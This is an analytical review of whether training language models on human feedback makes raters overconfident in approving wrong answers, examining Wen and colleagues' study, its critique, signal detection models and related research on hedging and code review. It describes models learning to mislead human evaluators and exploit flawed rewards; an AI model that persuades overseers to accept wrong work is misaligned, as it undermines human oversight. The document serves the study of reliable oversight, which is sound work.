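| All wrong answers approved | 41 | 65 | 65 |
| *F*₂ | 49% | 49% | 69% |
| Mean confidence in false approvals | 87% | 87% | 92% |

In both cases, raters approve more wrong answers with full confidence, but they are more confident in a typical false approval than before only in the last column. To show that increase in confidence, the share of wrong answers approved at 100% would have to grow faster than the false approval rate, by more than 59% for the task-specific reward and more than 50% for the general one.

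On programming, raters may even have become less confident, on average, in their false approvals. Suppose they originally approved 30 of 100 wrong programs, 20 of them at 100% confidence. If they later approved 18 more, 6 at 100% and 12 at 75%, *F*₂ would fall from 67% to 54%. More generally, if over half of the original false approvals were at 100% and less than half of the additional ones were, *F*₂ must have fallen. Some raters may have moved only one step up the scale, from "unsure" to 75%, which is enough to turn a rejection into a false approval.

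The sample is also too small to detect a modest change. With about 41 false approvals before training and 65 after, the difference between the two values of *F*₂ would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it would have to be about 20 points to stand out clearly from chance. For programming, with about 30 and 48 false approvals, the difference would have to be about 23 points.

A clear rise in *F*₂ would not show whether raters had lost the ability to tell their right approvals from their wrong ones, because that also depends on their confidence in correct outputs. Suppose *F*₂ rose from 49% to 69%, as in the last column, while the share of true approvals marked 100% rose from 70% to 90%. Raters would be more confident in both their right and wrong approvals, but AUROC2 for approvals would be 0.605 both times. The researchers also collected ratings of correct outputs, so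 this comparison would not require another experiment.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that RLHF tends to make models express too much confidence in their answers. Studies of models' confidence can't show whether raters became more confident in wrong approvals, because a rater may not believe a model that sounds certain. Only raters' ratings of their own confidence can show that.

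### The effect of the bonus

For each program, Wen and colleagues paid raters according to their verdict and their confidence in it. If *p* is the chance that the rater's verdict is right, the average payments are:

| Rater's mark | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8*p* dollars |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2*p* dollars |
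| Unsure | $2 | $2 | 2 dollars |

If *p* is the rater's chance of being right, claiming 100% pays more on average than claiming 75% when 1 + 8*p* is greater than 2 + 2*p*, which is true for any *p* above 1/6, and more than answering "unsure" for any *p* above 1/8. A rater who picks the more likely of two verdicts always has a *p* of at least 1/2, so claiming 100% always pays the most on average. A rater with no idea whether a program works would earn an average of $5 by guessing and claiming 100%, $3 by guessing and claiming 75%, and $2 by answering "unsure".

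The researchers wanted to discourage raters from choosing "unsure". They acknowledge that the payments are not a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the confidence marks as true probabilities. Discouraging "unsure" may also have affected the false approval rate, because "unsure" counted as not approving, and some raters who would have chosen it instead had to judge the output correct or incorrect.

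On programming, the bonus makes a mark of 75% more informative than a mark of 100%, which may reflect either real certainty or a wish to earn more. A rater with a 75% chance of being right would earn $3.50 on average by marking 75%, instead of $7 by marking 100%. Raters who marked 75% anyway may have wanted to report their doubts honestly, or may not have worked out the payments. In either case, the growth in approvals marked 75% suggests that many of the misled raters still had some doubt.

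In the reading task, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, regardless of how confident they said they were. They had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully. The bonus therefore cannot explain why they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence.

The payments were the same before and after training, and raters did not know which version they were judging, so the programming bonus cannot by itself explain a change between the versions. It can, however, hide one. If every rater had followed the incentive, they would have given every approval the top mark, and *F*₂ would have been 100% both times, whatever they believed.

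### A model trained on correct answers

In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues tested the effect of an accurate reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

Accuracy improved on both tasks, while approvals rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This is evidence that how much reinforcement learning misleads raters depends on what it rewards.

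The reading part is a less clean comparison than it seems, because the new reward was not only accurate but also ignored the argument entirely. The researchers report that the arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". An accurate reward that also favored well-written arguments might have made wrong answers more convincing too.

On programming, the researchers report that raters became "more confident and calibrated". Higher confidence after RLHF can thus be justified if the outputs have improved. Better calibration does not necessarily mean that raters became better at judging programs, because even raters who report 100% confidence in every approval become better calibrated when more of the programs they approve are correct.

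### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and reran part of it. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and encouraged the model to exploit its reward.

The critics' main objection concerns the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was necessary, but not this much. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 88.6% of the training examples insufficient. Given the full passages, it answered 95% of the same questions correctly, which is some reason to trust its ratings.

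A model in this position would gain little by learning to answer correctly. If it answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would rise from about 52% to about 56%, unless the wording of the options gave the answer away. When the critics repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. With two options, giving the same letter every time is right about half the time.

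The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the options and the model's argument but none of the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage. Wen and colleagues list the inputs for each stage of training in an appendix table that does not include the passage, but they do not discuss its absence or mention the shortening.

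Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can handle longer texts, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, the critics kept the new model and the new instructions but again removed most of the passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original pattern, although the critics say in their summary that it does. The choice of model or the instructions must also have mattered. The persuasion problem may still have been present in this run, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may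 be learning to argue better for wrong answers.

The objections to the programming task are weaker. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest this may have encouraged dense code that is hard for raters to read, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the training for this task, or for the reading task with the task-specific reward.

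In a reply that appeared with the critique, Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the rewards were intentional, because they wanted to study what happens under flawed supervision. They say they neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They describe shortened inputs as common in popular training software and likely at companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories. They also argue that a reward model without the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long text.

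This last argument has some force. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a rater could read only about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes. But the raters in the experiment could at least search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model could not check anything. The critics make a similar point about the labels used for the task-specific reward, which came from earlier research in which the judges also could not read the whole passage but had a tool that showed which quotations were genuine.

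The critics do not deny that training on human feedback can encourage a model to mislead people. Carroll also co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which warns that such training gives models an incentive to manipulate vulnerable users. That study used simulated users, so it does not measure human raters' confidence.

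The dispute affects how far the results apply to other models more than it affects the ratings themselves. Human raters read the trained model's arguments and approved about two thirds of the wrong answers, regardless of how the model learned to write those arguments. But a model with full information and a better reward might not learn to write them. This doubt applies most to the reading task, which also provided the clearest sign of greater confidence. The programming experiment is less disputed, but raters were hesitant about most of the additional false approvals, and the bonus distorted their ratings.

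Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows how raters would respond to their corrected model. After training, it gave 28 wrong answers per 100, down from 51. If its wrong answers became as persuasive as those in the original experiment with the general reward, the false approval rate would rise from 46.7% to 70.2%, but the number of false approvals per 100 answers would fall from about 24 to about 20. The accuracy figures don't show whether raters would approve those 20 with more or less confidence than before.

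## Why would confidence rise, and does that mean raters have lost insight into their errors?

Suppose a larger experiment than the one by Wen and colleagues showed that raters are more confident in a typical false approval after a model is trained on feedback. The model's wrong outputs might look better to raters who judge them just as they did before, or the raters might have begun to overlook signs of error. Only the second change would mean that raters had lost insight into their errors.

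### When only the outputs change

A simple model based on signal detection theory shows how confidence can rise without any change in the rater. Each output gives the rater an impression of its quality, *x*. The rater approves if *x* is above 0 and is highly confident if *x* is above 1. Impressions of correct outputs have a mean of 1 and impressions of wrong ones a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Training then leaves impressions of correct outputs unchanged but raises the mean for wrong ones to 0, for example by removing the obvious bugs from programs that still don't work.

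| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs before training | Wrong outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean impression | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Share approved | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Share approved with high confidence | 50% | 2% | 16% |
| Highly confident share of approvals | 59% | 14% | 32% |

After training, the rater is highly confident in 32% of false approvals, up from 14%. Wrong outputs that passed the approval threshold usually did so narrowly before training, but afterwards more of them pass it by a wide margin.

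The rater's insight has not changed, in the sense that their confidence still reflects all the evidence behind the verdict. The M-ratio is 1 before and after, and the rater is still much less confident in false approvals than in true ones. But the confidence ratings are now less useful to a developer, because wrong outputs resemble correct ones more closely (*d′* has dropped from 2 to 1). AUROC2 for approvals falls from 0.73 to 0.64, and nobody could do better with only the same impressions to go on.

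### Confidence that used to be accurate

The same change makes the rater's percentages wrong. If correct and wrong outputs are equally common, the chance that an output with impression *x* is correct is

$$P_{\text{before}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}\qquad P_{\text{after}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1/2)}}$$

An output that gave the rater an impression of 1 had an 88% chance of being correct before training and has a 62% chance afterwards. A rater who learned from experience to say "88%" at that point was well calibrated and is now overconfident, without having done anything differently. At the approval threshold, the chance of being correct has dropped from 50% to 38%, so the rater now approves some outputs that are more likely to be wrong than right. The share of highly confident approvals that are correct has fallen from 96% to 76%, and the share for less confident approvals has fallen from 72% to 50%.

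To be 88% sure again, the rater would need an impression of at least 2.5, which only 7% of correct outputs give. Moving the approval threshold to 0.5, where an output is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, would cut the false approval rate from 50% to 31%, but the rater would then approve only 69% of correct outputs.

Calibration also depends on how often the AI model is right. If training had also made four out of five outputs correct, an impression of 1 would mean an 87% chance that the output was correct, and the rater's old percentage would be almost accurate. Wen and colleagues found hardly any change in the model's accuracy, so no such improvement offset the more convincing errors.

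Raters who never learn which of their approvals were wrong can't notice that their confidence no longer matches their accuracy. Even with feedback, people may adjust slowly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people decide in 50 rounds whether to rely on an AI's answers about obscure capital cities, and told them after each round whether they had decided well. When the AI sounded sure only if it was right, people learned almost perfectly when to rely on it. A group that saw five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions made the right decision in 86% of the rounds without misleading wording, compared with 98% for a group that saw five needlessly hesitant correct answers instead. Each group had only 25 people, and the experiment measured whether they relied on the AI, not how sure they were of their own judgment. But it gives some reason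 to doubt that raters would quickly adjust their confidence after a change they didn't know about.

### Evidence for and evidence against

In the impression model, a single number determines both the rater's verdict and their confidence, but perception experiments suggest that people sometimes base the two on different evidence.

In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) showed people a cloud of moving dots for 0.7 seconds and asked whether it was moving up or down, and how sure they were. The movement fluctuated at random, so the researchers could work out how a brief excess in either direction affected the answers. Movement in the chosen direction and movement in the opposite direction affected the choice about equally, but confidence depended mostly on movement in the chosen direction. An experiment on the brightness of flickering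 bars gave the same result.

In *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017) found that people can register evidence against their choice yet make little use of it when judging how sure they are. They recorded brain activity from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients, who judged whether degraded pictures showed faces or houses. Signals for the option that a patient did not choose helped to predict the choice, but not the patient's confidence.

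Maniscalco, Peters and Lau (2016), in *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation*, worked out an odd consequence of such neglect. Their participants judged whether a faint striped pattern was on the left or the right. The pattern's contrast was fixed on one side and varied on the other. When the variable pattern has high contrast, a person will miss it only if chance produces an even stronger impression of a pattern on the fixed side. Someone whose confidence depends on that impression alone will feel very sure of the mistake. Raising the variable pattern's contrast should therefore improve accuracy but make people worse at telling their correct answers from their errors when they choose the fixed side. The researchers found this effect in all four people whose data they analyzed, each of whom completed about 4,000 trials.

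An invented example applies this to raters. A rater checking an output forms one impression of the evidence for it (support) and another of the evidence against it (objections). Correct outputs average 1 for support and 0 for objections, wrong outputs average the reverse, and each impression has a standard deviation of 1. Two raters approve whenever support exceeds objections, so they always give the same verdicts. The balanced rater is highly confident if support exceeds objections by at least 1.1, and the one-sided rater is highly confident if support alone exceeds 1. Both are highly confident in 62% of their true approvals. The table shows their false approvals for the original wrong outputs and for two altered versions.

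| | Original wrong outputs | More support | More visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean support and mean objections | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| False approval rate | 24% | 50% | 8% |
| Highly confident share, balanced rater | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Highly confident share, one-sided rater | 45% | 75% | 66% |

Extra support for an output, such as the fabricated statistics that convinced one of Wen and colleagues' raters, makes both raters surer of their false approvals. But the one-sided rater is then more confident when wrong (75%) than when right (62%), so a developer who uses the confidence marks to choose which outputs to recheck would be misled. Making errors more visible greatly reduces both raters' false approvals. The balanced rater is also less sure of the few that remain, while the one-sided rater is surer of them than before.

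Researchers disagree about whether people generally neglect contrary evidence. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) analyzed nine datasets from 176 people who judged whether eight colored shapes were on average red or blue. Participants' confidence depended more on the evidence against their choice than on the evidence for it. The researchers attribute this to people giving most weight to colors near the border between red and blue. In a mostly red group, the bluish shapes are nearest that border. In a new experiment, moving the border changed which shapes influenced confidence, even though the groups of purple shapes were identical.

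The one-sided account has also usually ranked poorly against other explanations, such as random noise in the confidence judgment, according to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*. Early studies had compared it mainly with a model that weighs both sides equally.

Neglecting contrary evidence may not be a mistake. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, calculated how an ideal observer's confidence should respond to evidence. When there are only two possible answers, evidence for the chosen answer and evidence for the alternative should count equally. When there are more, evidence for the chosen answer should count more than evidence for any single alternative, and if there are n alternatives with equal support, it should count n times as much. A program can fail in many ways, so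 if a rater has ten equally plausible faults in mind, evidence that the program works should affect confidence ten times as much as a sign of one particular fault. Signs of different faults still add up, so this would not excuse a rater who ignored several of them.

When Maniscalco and colleagues had four participants bet points on their answers and told them the result every time, two no longer showed one-sided confidence and two still did. The researchers conclude that this pattern may be a habit rather than a fixed limit of the brain.

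All of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, and most of the decisions took about a second. *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments* extends the finding to judgments about words that describe personality, which is a little closer to reading an argument. But a rater who spends ten minutes on a program can search for contrary evidence and write it down, and none of these experiments shows whether such raters would still ignore it when rating their confidence.

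### Ease of reading

Psychologists call information "fluent" when people take it in easily, and a fluent output might make a rater confident just because it felt easy to check. In a perceptual experiment with 15 people, *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* reports that a stronger stimulus made people faster (877 milliseconds, compared with 908) and more confident, with no detectable gain in accuracy. This fits the idea, but because the experiment varied the strength of the evidence, ease may have been a side effect rather than the cause of the confidence.

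Evidence from AI outputs is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and raters noticed. The trained model's incorrect programs, however, were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters still approved more of them, so easier reading can't explain the increase.

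*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closest to a direct test, though it did not measure how confident raters were. The researchers told language models to answer either in short, simple words or in complex, technical language. Raters reported factual errors about equally often in both styles, with no significant difference. The researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, so the raters' reports did not reflect those answers' greater accuracy.

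### Assertive tone

The evidence on tone does come from people rating AI outputs. Hosking and colleagues also told the models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. Raters missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the tone was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers did the expert checking themselves, on 300 examples for each type of error, and admit that their judgments were not strictly unbiased.

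An AI can have this effect without sounding emphatic. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with something like "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it began as a plain statement. When it began with a phrase expressing doubt, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

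*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that hedges can also lower people's estimate of whether an output is right. When the researchers added hedges to exactly those statements that were wrong, people accepted 34% of the wrong statements instead of 59%. People rated the AI's confidence 50 points lower and its correctness 17 points lower. Acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. In practice, nobody knows in advance which statements are wrong. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 13 of the 42 hedges landed on correct statements, and acceptance did not differ significantly from acceptance without hedges.

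Tone could therefore raise confidence in false approvals, but it need not reduce insight. Suppose that, in the first model, a more assertive tone adds 1 to the rater's impression of every output, correct or wrong. This has the same effect as lowering both thresholds by 1. The rater approves more wrong outputs and is more confident in both true and false approvals, but AUROC2 for approvals doesn't fall. Insight would suffer if training removed hedges that had appeared mostly in wrong outputs, because the rater would lose a useful warning.

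### Passing the rater's own tests

Someone who has tested a program and seen it pass has good reason to feel confident, as long as the tests catch most errors. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a rater tried.

Suppose that half of all programs are correct, that correct programs always pass a rater's tests, and that one in ten wrong programs also passes. A program that passes then has a 91% chance of being correct. If training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to six in ten, that chance drops to 62%. The rater has done the same work and seen the same result, so their confidence would probably not change.

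A rater who relies only on tests cannot tell true approvals from false ones, before or after the model is trained, because every approved program has passed the tests. Reading the code could give raters reason to doubt, but the researchers report that raters relied more on tests when programs were hard to follow. Raters can therefore become less aware of their false approvals even if they ignore nothing they have seen, because training the model has removed some of what used to make them hesitate.

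This explanation, too, comes from people rating real AI outputs. The approvals are well documented, but the evidence linking them to confidence comes from individual cases, such as the rater who was 100% sure of a program after it passed four tests. For many of the additional false approvals, raters were only 75% sure, so they did not always treat passing tests as proof.

### Why trained models hedge less

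If hedges make people doubt an answer, training on people's approval may teach a model to leave them out. The first evidence was indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, an RLHF-trained model, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

Zhou and colleagues found that, in several public collections of human comparisons, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strong expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, which suggests that raters disliked doubt rather than favored certainty. The difference in hedging is small, and it doesn't prove that raters punished hedges, because hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways. A reward model trained on such data showed a much stronger bias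 against hedges, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges, although the test answers contained only an opening phrase.

Leng and colleagues made two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. Reward models rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when human raters had originally rejected the answer. The researchers then trained reward models to rate high confidence above low confidence only for the better answers. On a grade-school math test, a language model trained with one of these reward models had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and was slightly more accurate. This supports the view that the reward causes at least part of the overconfidence.

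Newer reward models still show this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a widely used ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the bias by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation of an answer, which suggests that reward models respond partly to the wording of a hedge and not only to what it implies about the answer.

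The resulting language models still express little doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Human preferences may not be the only cause. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on math, medical and science questions, telling them the penalty for a wrong answer and allowing them to decline. They almost never declined, however high the penalty. The paper points to evidence that training on automatically checked answers can also make models less likely to decline. Such training may reward lucky guesses but not an honest "I don't know".

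Other rewards push models toward too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a penalty for hedging because a model could otherwise score well with its automated judge by being vague. Each hedge beyond an allowance, which is larger for longer descriptions, cuts the reward by about 10%, and five excess hedges cut it by 39%. Whether a reward encourages hedging or confidence depends on whether the judge penalizes doubt or error more.

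These studies suggest a loop in which raters mark down answers that express doubt, the reward model penalizes doubt more heavily than they do, the language model stops hedging, and raters then trust its errors more. There is evidence for each step, but none of these studies traced the whole loop through to raters' confidence in their own verdicts. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues may have included this effect, but the content of the arguments also changed, so tone alone can't explain the result.

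### Telling the explanations apart

Confidence in wrong outputs alone does not show what has changed. In the next table, the false approval rate rises from 16% to 50% in every row. The first three rows come from the impression model, and the last shows a rater whose confidence marks are no longer related to whether an approval is right.

| | Highly confident share of false approvals | Highly confident share of true approvals | AUROC2 for approvals | M-ratio for approvals |
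|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 59% | 0.73 | 1 |
| Only wrong outputs look better | 32% | 59% | 0.64 | 1 |
| All outputs look better | 32% | 86% | 0.77 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs look better and insight is gone | 59% | 59% | 0.50 | 0 |

The middle two rows differ only in the ratings of correct outputs, so a study needs each rater's verdict and confidence for both correct and wrong outputs, before and after training, along with gold labels. It should compare the observed fall in AUROC2 with the fall that the greater difficulty would cause for an ideal rater. With 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs after training, the standard error of AUROC2 would be about 0.04 if the ratings were independent. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.64 from 0.50, but not to detect a slight loss of insight.

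Higher confidence in false approvals than in true ones would be a strong sign of trouble, because an ideal rater in the impression model never shows that pattern. An innocent explanation to rule out first is that wrong outputs vary more in how impressive they seem than correct ones do, so the most impressive outputs may include a surprisingly large share of wrong ones.

To find out whether raters neglect contrary evidence, researchers would have to vary the supporting and contrary evidence separately. They could give different raters copies of the same wrong answer, one with a convincing quotation added and another with the error made easier to spot. If raters weigh both kinds of evidence, making the error more visible should make them less sure of the false approvals that remain. If they consider only the supporting evidence, it should make them surer. Raters could also record each test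 result or doubtful passage as they find it, so that researchers can see whether evidence that nearly changed the verdict lowered the confidence rating. Changing only an answer's tone would show how much of the effect comes from wording.

Feedback could help show whether raters' confidence is merely out of date. Researchers could tell raters how many of their 100% marks on the new model's outputs were right, then give them a fresh batch. If the raters had only been using percentages that fit the old model, their calibration should improve while their M-ratio stays near 1. If their M-ratio starts low and rises, they had evidence they weren't using, but if it stays low, the feedback hasn't helped them use what they noticed.

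## Do other studies of people checking AI work find misplaced confidence?

Raters could be too sure of their wrong approvals even if feedback training didn't cause it. Several groups of researchers have recorded how confident people were when checking an AI's work. None compared a model before and after feedback training, so their results can't establish how RLHF affects raters. The results do indicate roughly how often people are confident in a wrong approval, and how much people's confidence would help someone find the errors.

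### Programmers and hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python build small functions with an AI coding agent. In each of two rounds, every participant did three tasks: one where the agent wrote correct code, one where its code had an obvious defect, and one where the defect was hidden. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, and only the obvious defect made the checks fail. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

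In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, and a test with cancelled charges would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. The researchers had results for 71 solutions with a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them and handed in the other 43 with it still there. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They had noticed the defect in only four of the 43 cases, so at least 30 of the confident ratings came from people who had not recognized the problem.

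| | Defect fixed | Defect not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, round one | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Mean confidence, round two | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Mean time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Mean self-rated thoroughness | 4.14 | 3.49 |

Over both rounds, participants were about 0.2 points more confident when they had fixed the defect. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, that gap would correspond to an AUROC2 of roughly 0.56. With 28 and 43 cases, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the data are consistent with both no insight and a modest amount. The comparison also differs from one between true and false approvals of a model's output, because participants who had fixed the defect were rating code they had just repaired, and ordinary raters seldom have that reason for confidence.

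Time spent and self-rated thoroughness separated the two groups better, but both may partly result from finding the defect. Repairing code takes time, and someone who has just found a bug has good reason to say that they checked carefully. Thoroughness ratings were also informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among the 16 participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the task with the fix. But participants who generally rated themselves high did not check more than those who rated themselves low.

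In 65 of the 71 cases of overconfidence, participants did some checking beyond the required minimum. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not understand what it meant. Their confidence was therefore often based on real checking that missed the defect, much like the confidence of Wen and colleagues' raters whose tests all passed.

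Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while mean confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). Participants' confidence did not predict their errors noticeably better than before. An obvious defect also seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat this pattern as suggestive.

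Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, yet the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. These groups had only six and seven members, and the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

The researchers planted the defects, so the experiment doesn't compare trained and untrained models. It does show how people respond to the kind of error a model might learn to make if it were rewarded for passing simple checks.

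In a larger experiment, confidence differed even less between right and wrong judgments. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. Participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Their mean confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly.

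Some of this flatness is expected because the task was hard. The two approval rates give a *d′* of only 0.62. In the standard signal detection model, even an ideal rater with that *d′* and the same readiness to approve would have an AUROC2 for approvals of about 0.61. With a standard deviation of one point, that would mean a difference in confidence of about 0.4 points between true and false approvals. The real difference was at most 0.16 points, so when rating their confidence, the programmers seem to have made little use of even the weak evidence that guided their verdicts.

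The cause could be how participants checked the assertions. They took 97 seconds on average to approve an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. For correct assertions, they took about as long whether they judged them rightly or wrongly. In a separate session, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked, and they often compared the assertion clause by clause with the function's description. This works when a condition is missing, but less well when every condition seems to be there and one is subtly wrong. In the main experiment, 90% of participants approved an assertion with a subtly wrong condition, which was supposed to test a function that finds the elements two lists have in common.

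Some assertions came with a comment that described them but left out a condition. With these incomplete comments, participants rated their confidence at 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no comment, and they were less accurate than with complete comments. Kaufman and colleagues showed that the text around an output can make people more confident without making their verdicts more accurate, though they did not vary how the models had been trained.

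### Time to question and research the answer

Better access to evidence might reduce some of this overconfidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Confirmation bias*. Both used difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine or surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

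In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability that it was right, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then revised both. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75%.

The researchers measured changes of mind in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a participant gave to the model's answer. On average, the log-odds rose by 1.51 when the model was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. These shifts would take someone who started at 50% to 82% and 69%, respectively. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but on average they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

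Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrong when the researchers first asked it, and 72 of the 192 participants still got that question right. The researchers read those 72 conversations to find out why. In 20, the model's replies supported the correct answer this time. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the correct answer from its replies. They would have had fewer such clues if the model had been consistently wrong.

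Half of the participants read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer, as in a very short debate. This made them less ready to follow the model, with an average shift of 1.07 instead of 1.60. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant improvement.

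Despite this, the participants who had not seen the arguments had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.329 compared with 0.376. (These figures probably add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score. On the usual scale, someone who always claimed certainty and was right 70% of the time would score only 0.30.) The researchers' explanation is that people who had not seen both arguments deferred to the model more, and the model was usually right. A group can therefore have a better Brier score and still be more easily misled when the model is wrong.

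In Study 2, which gave people much more time, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers by GPT-4 over several weeks. For each question, they used a slider to rate how likely each possible answer was to be correct before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

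After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Once again, their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, by 0.72 in log-odds. The suggested research questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent the rise in confidence in wrong answers either.

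Research should have had the opposite effect on the wrong answers. When someone weighs a piece of evidence *e* correctly, the log-odds that the answer is right change by the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio compares how likely *e* would be if the answer were right with how likely it would be if the answer were wrong. For answers that really are wrong, this change is zero or negative on average:

$$E\left[\,\log\frac{P(e\mid\text{right})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}\;\Big|\;\text{wrong}\right]\le 0$$

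A single search can mislead even a perfect reasoner, but over many wrong answers, a perfect reasoner's average confidence in them should not rise after searching. The participants must therefore have misjudged some of what they found, or not yet fully taken the model's answer into account when they moved the slider the second time.

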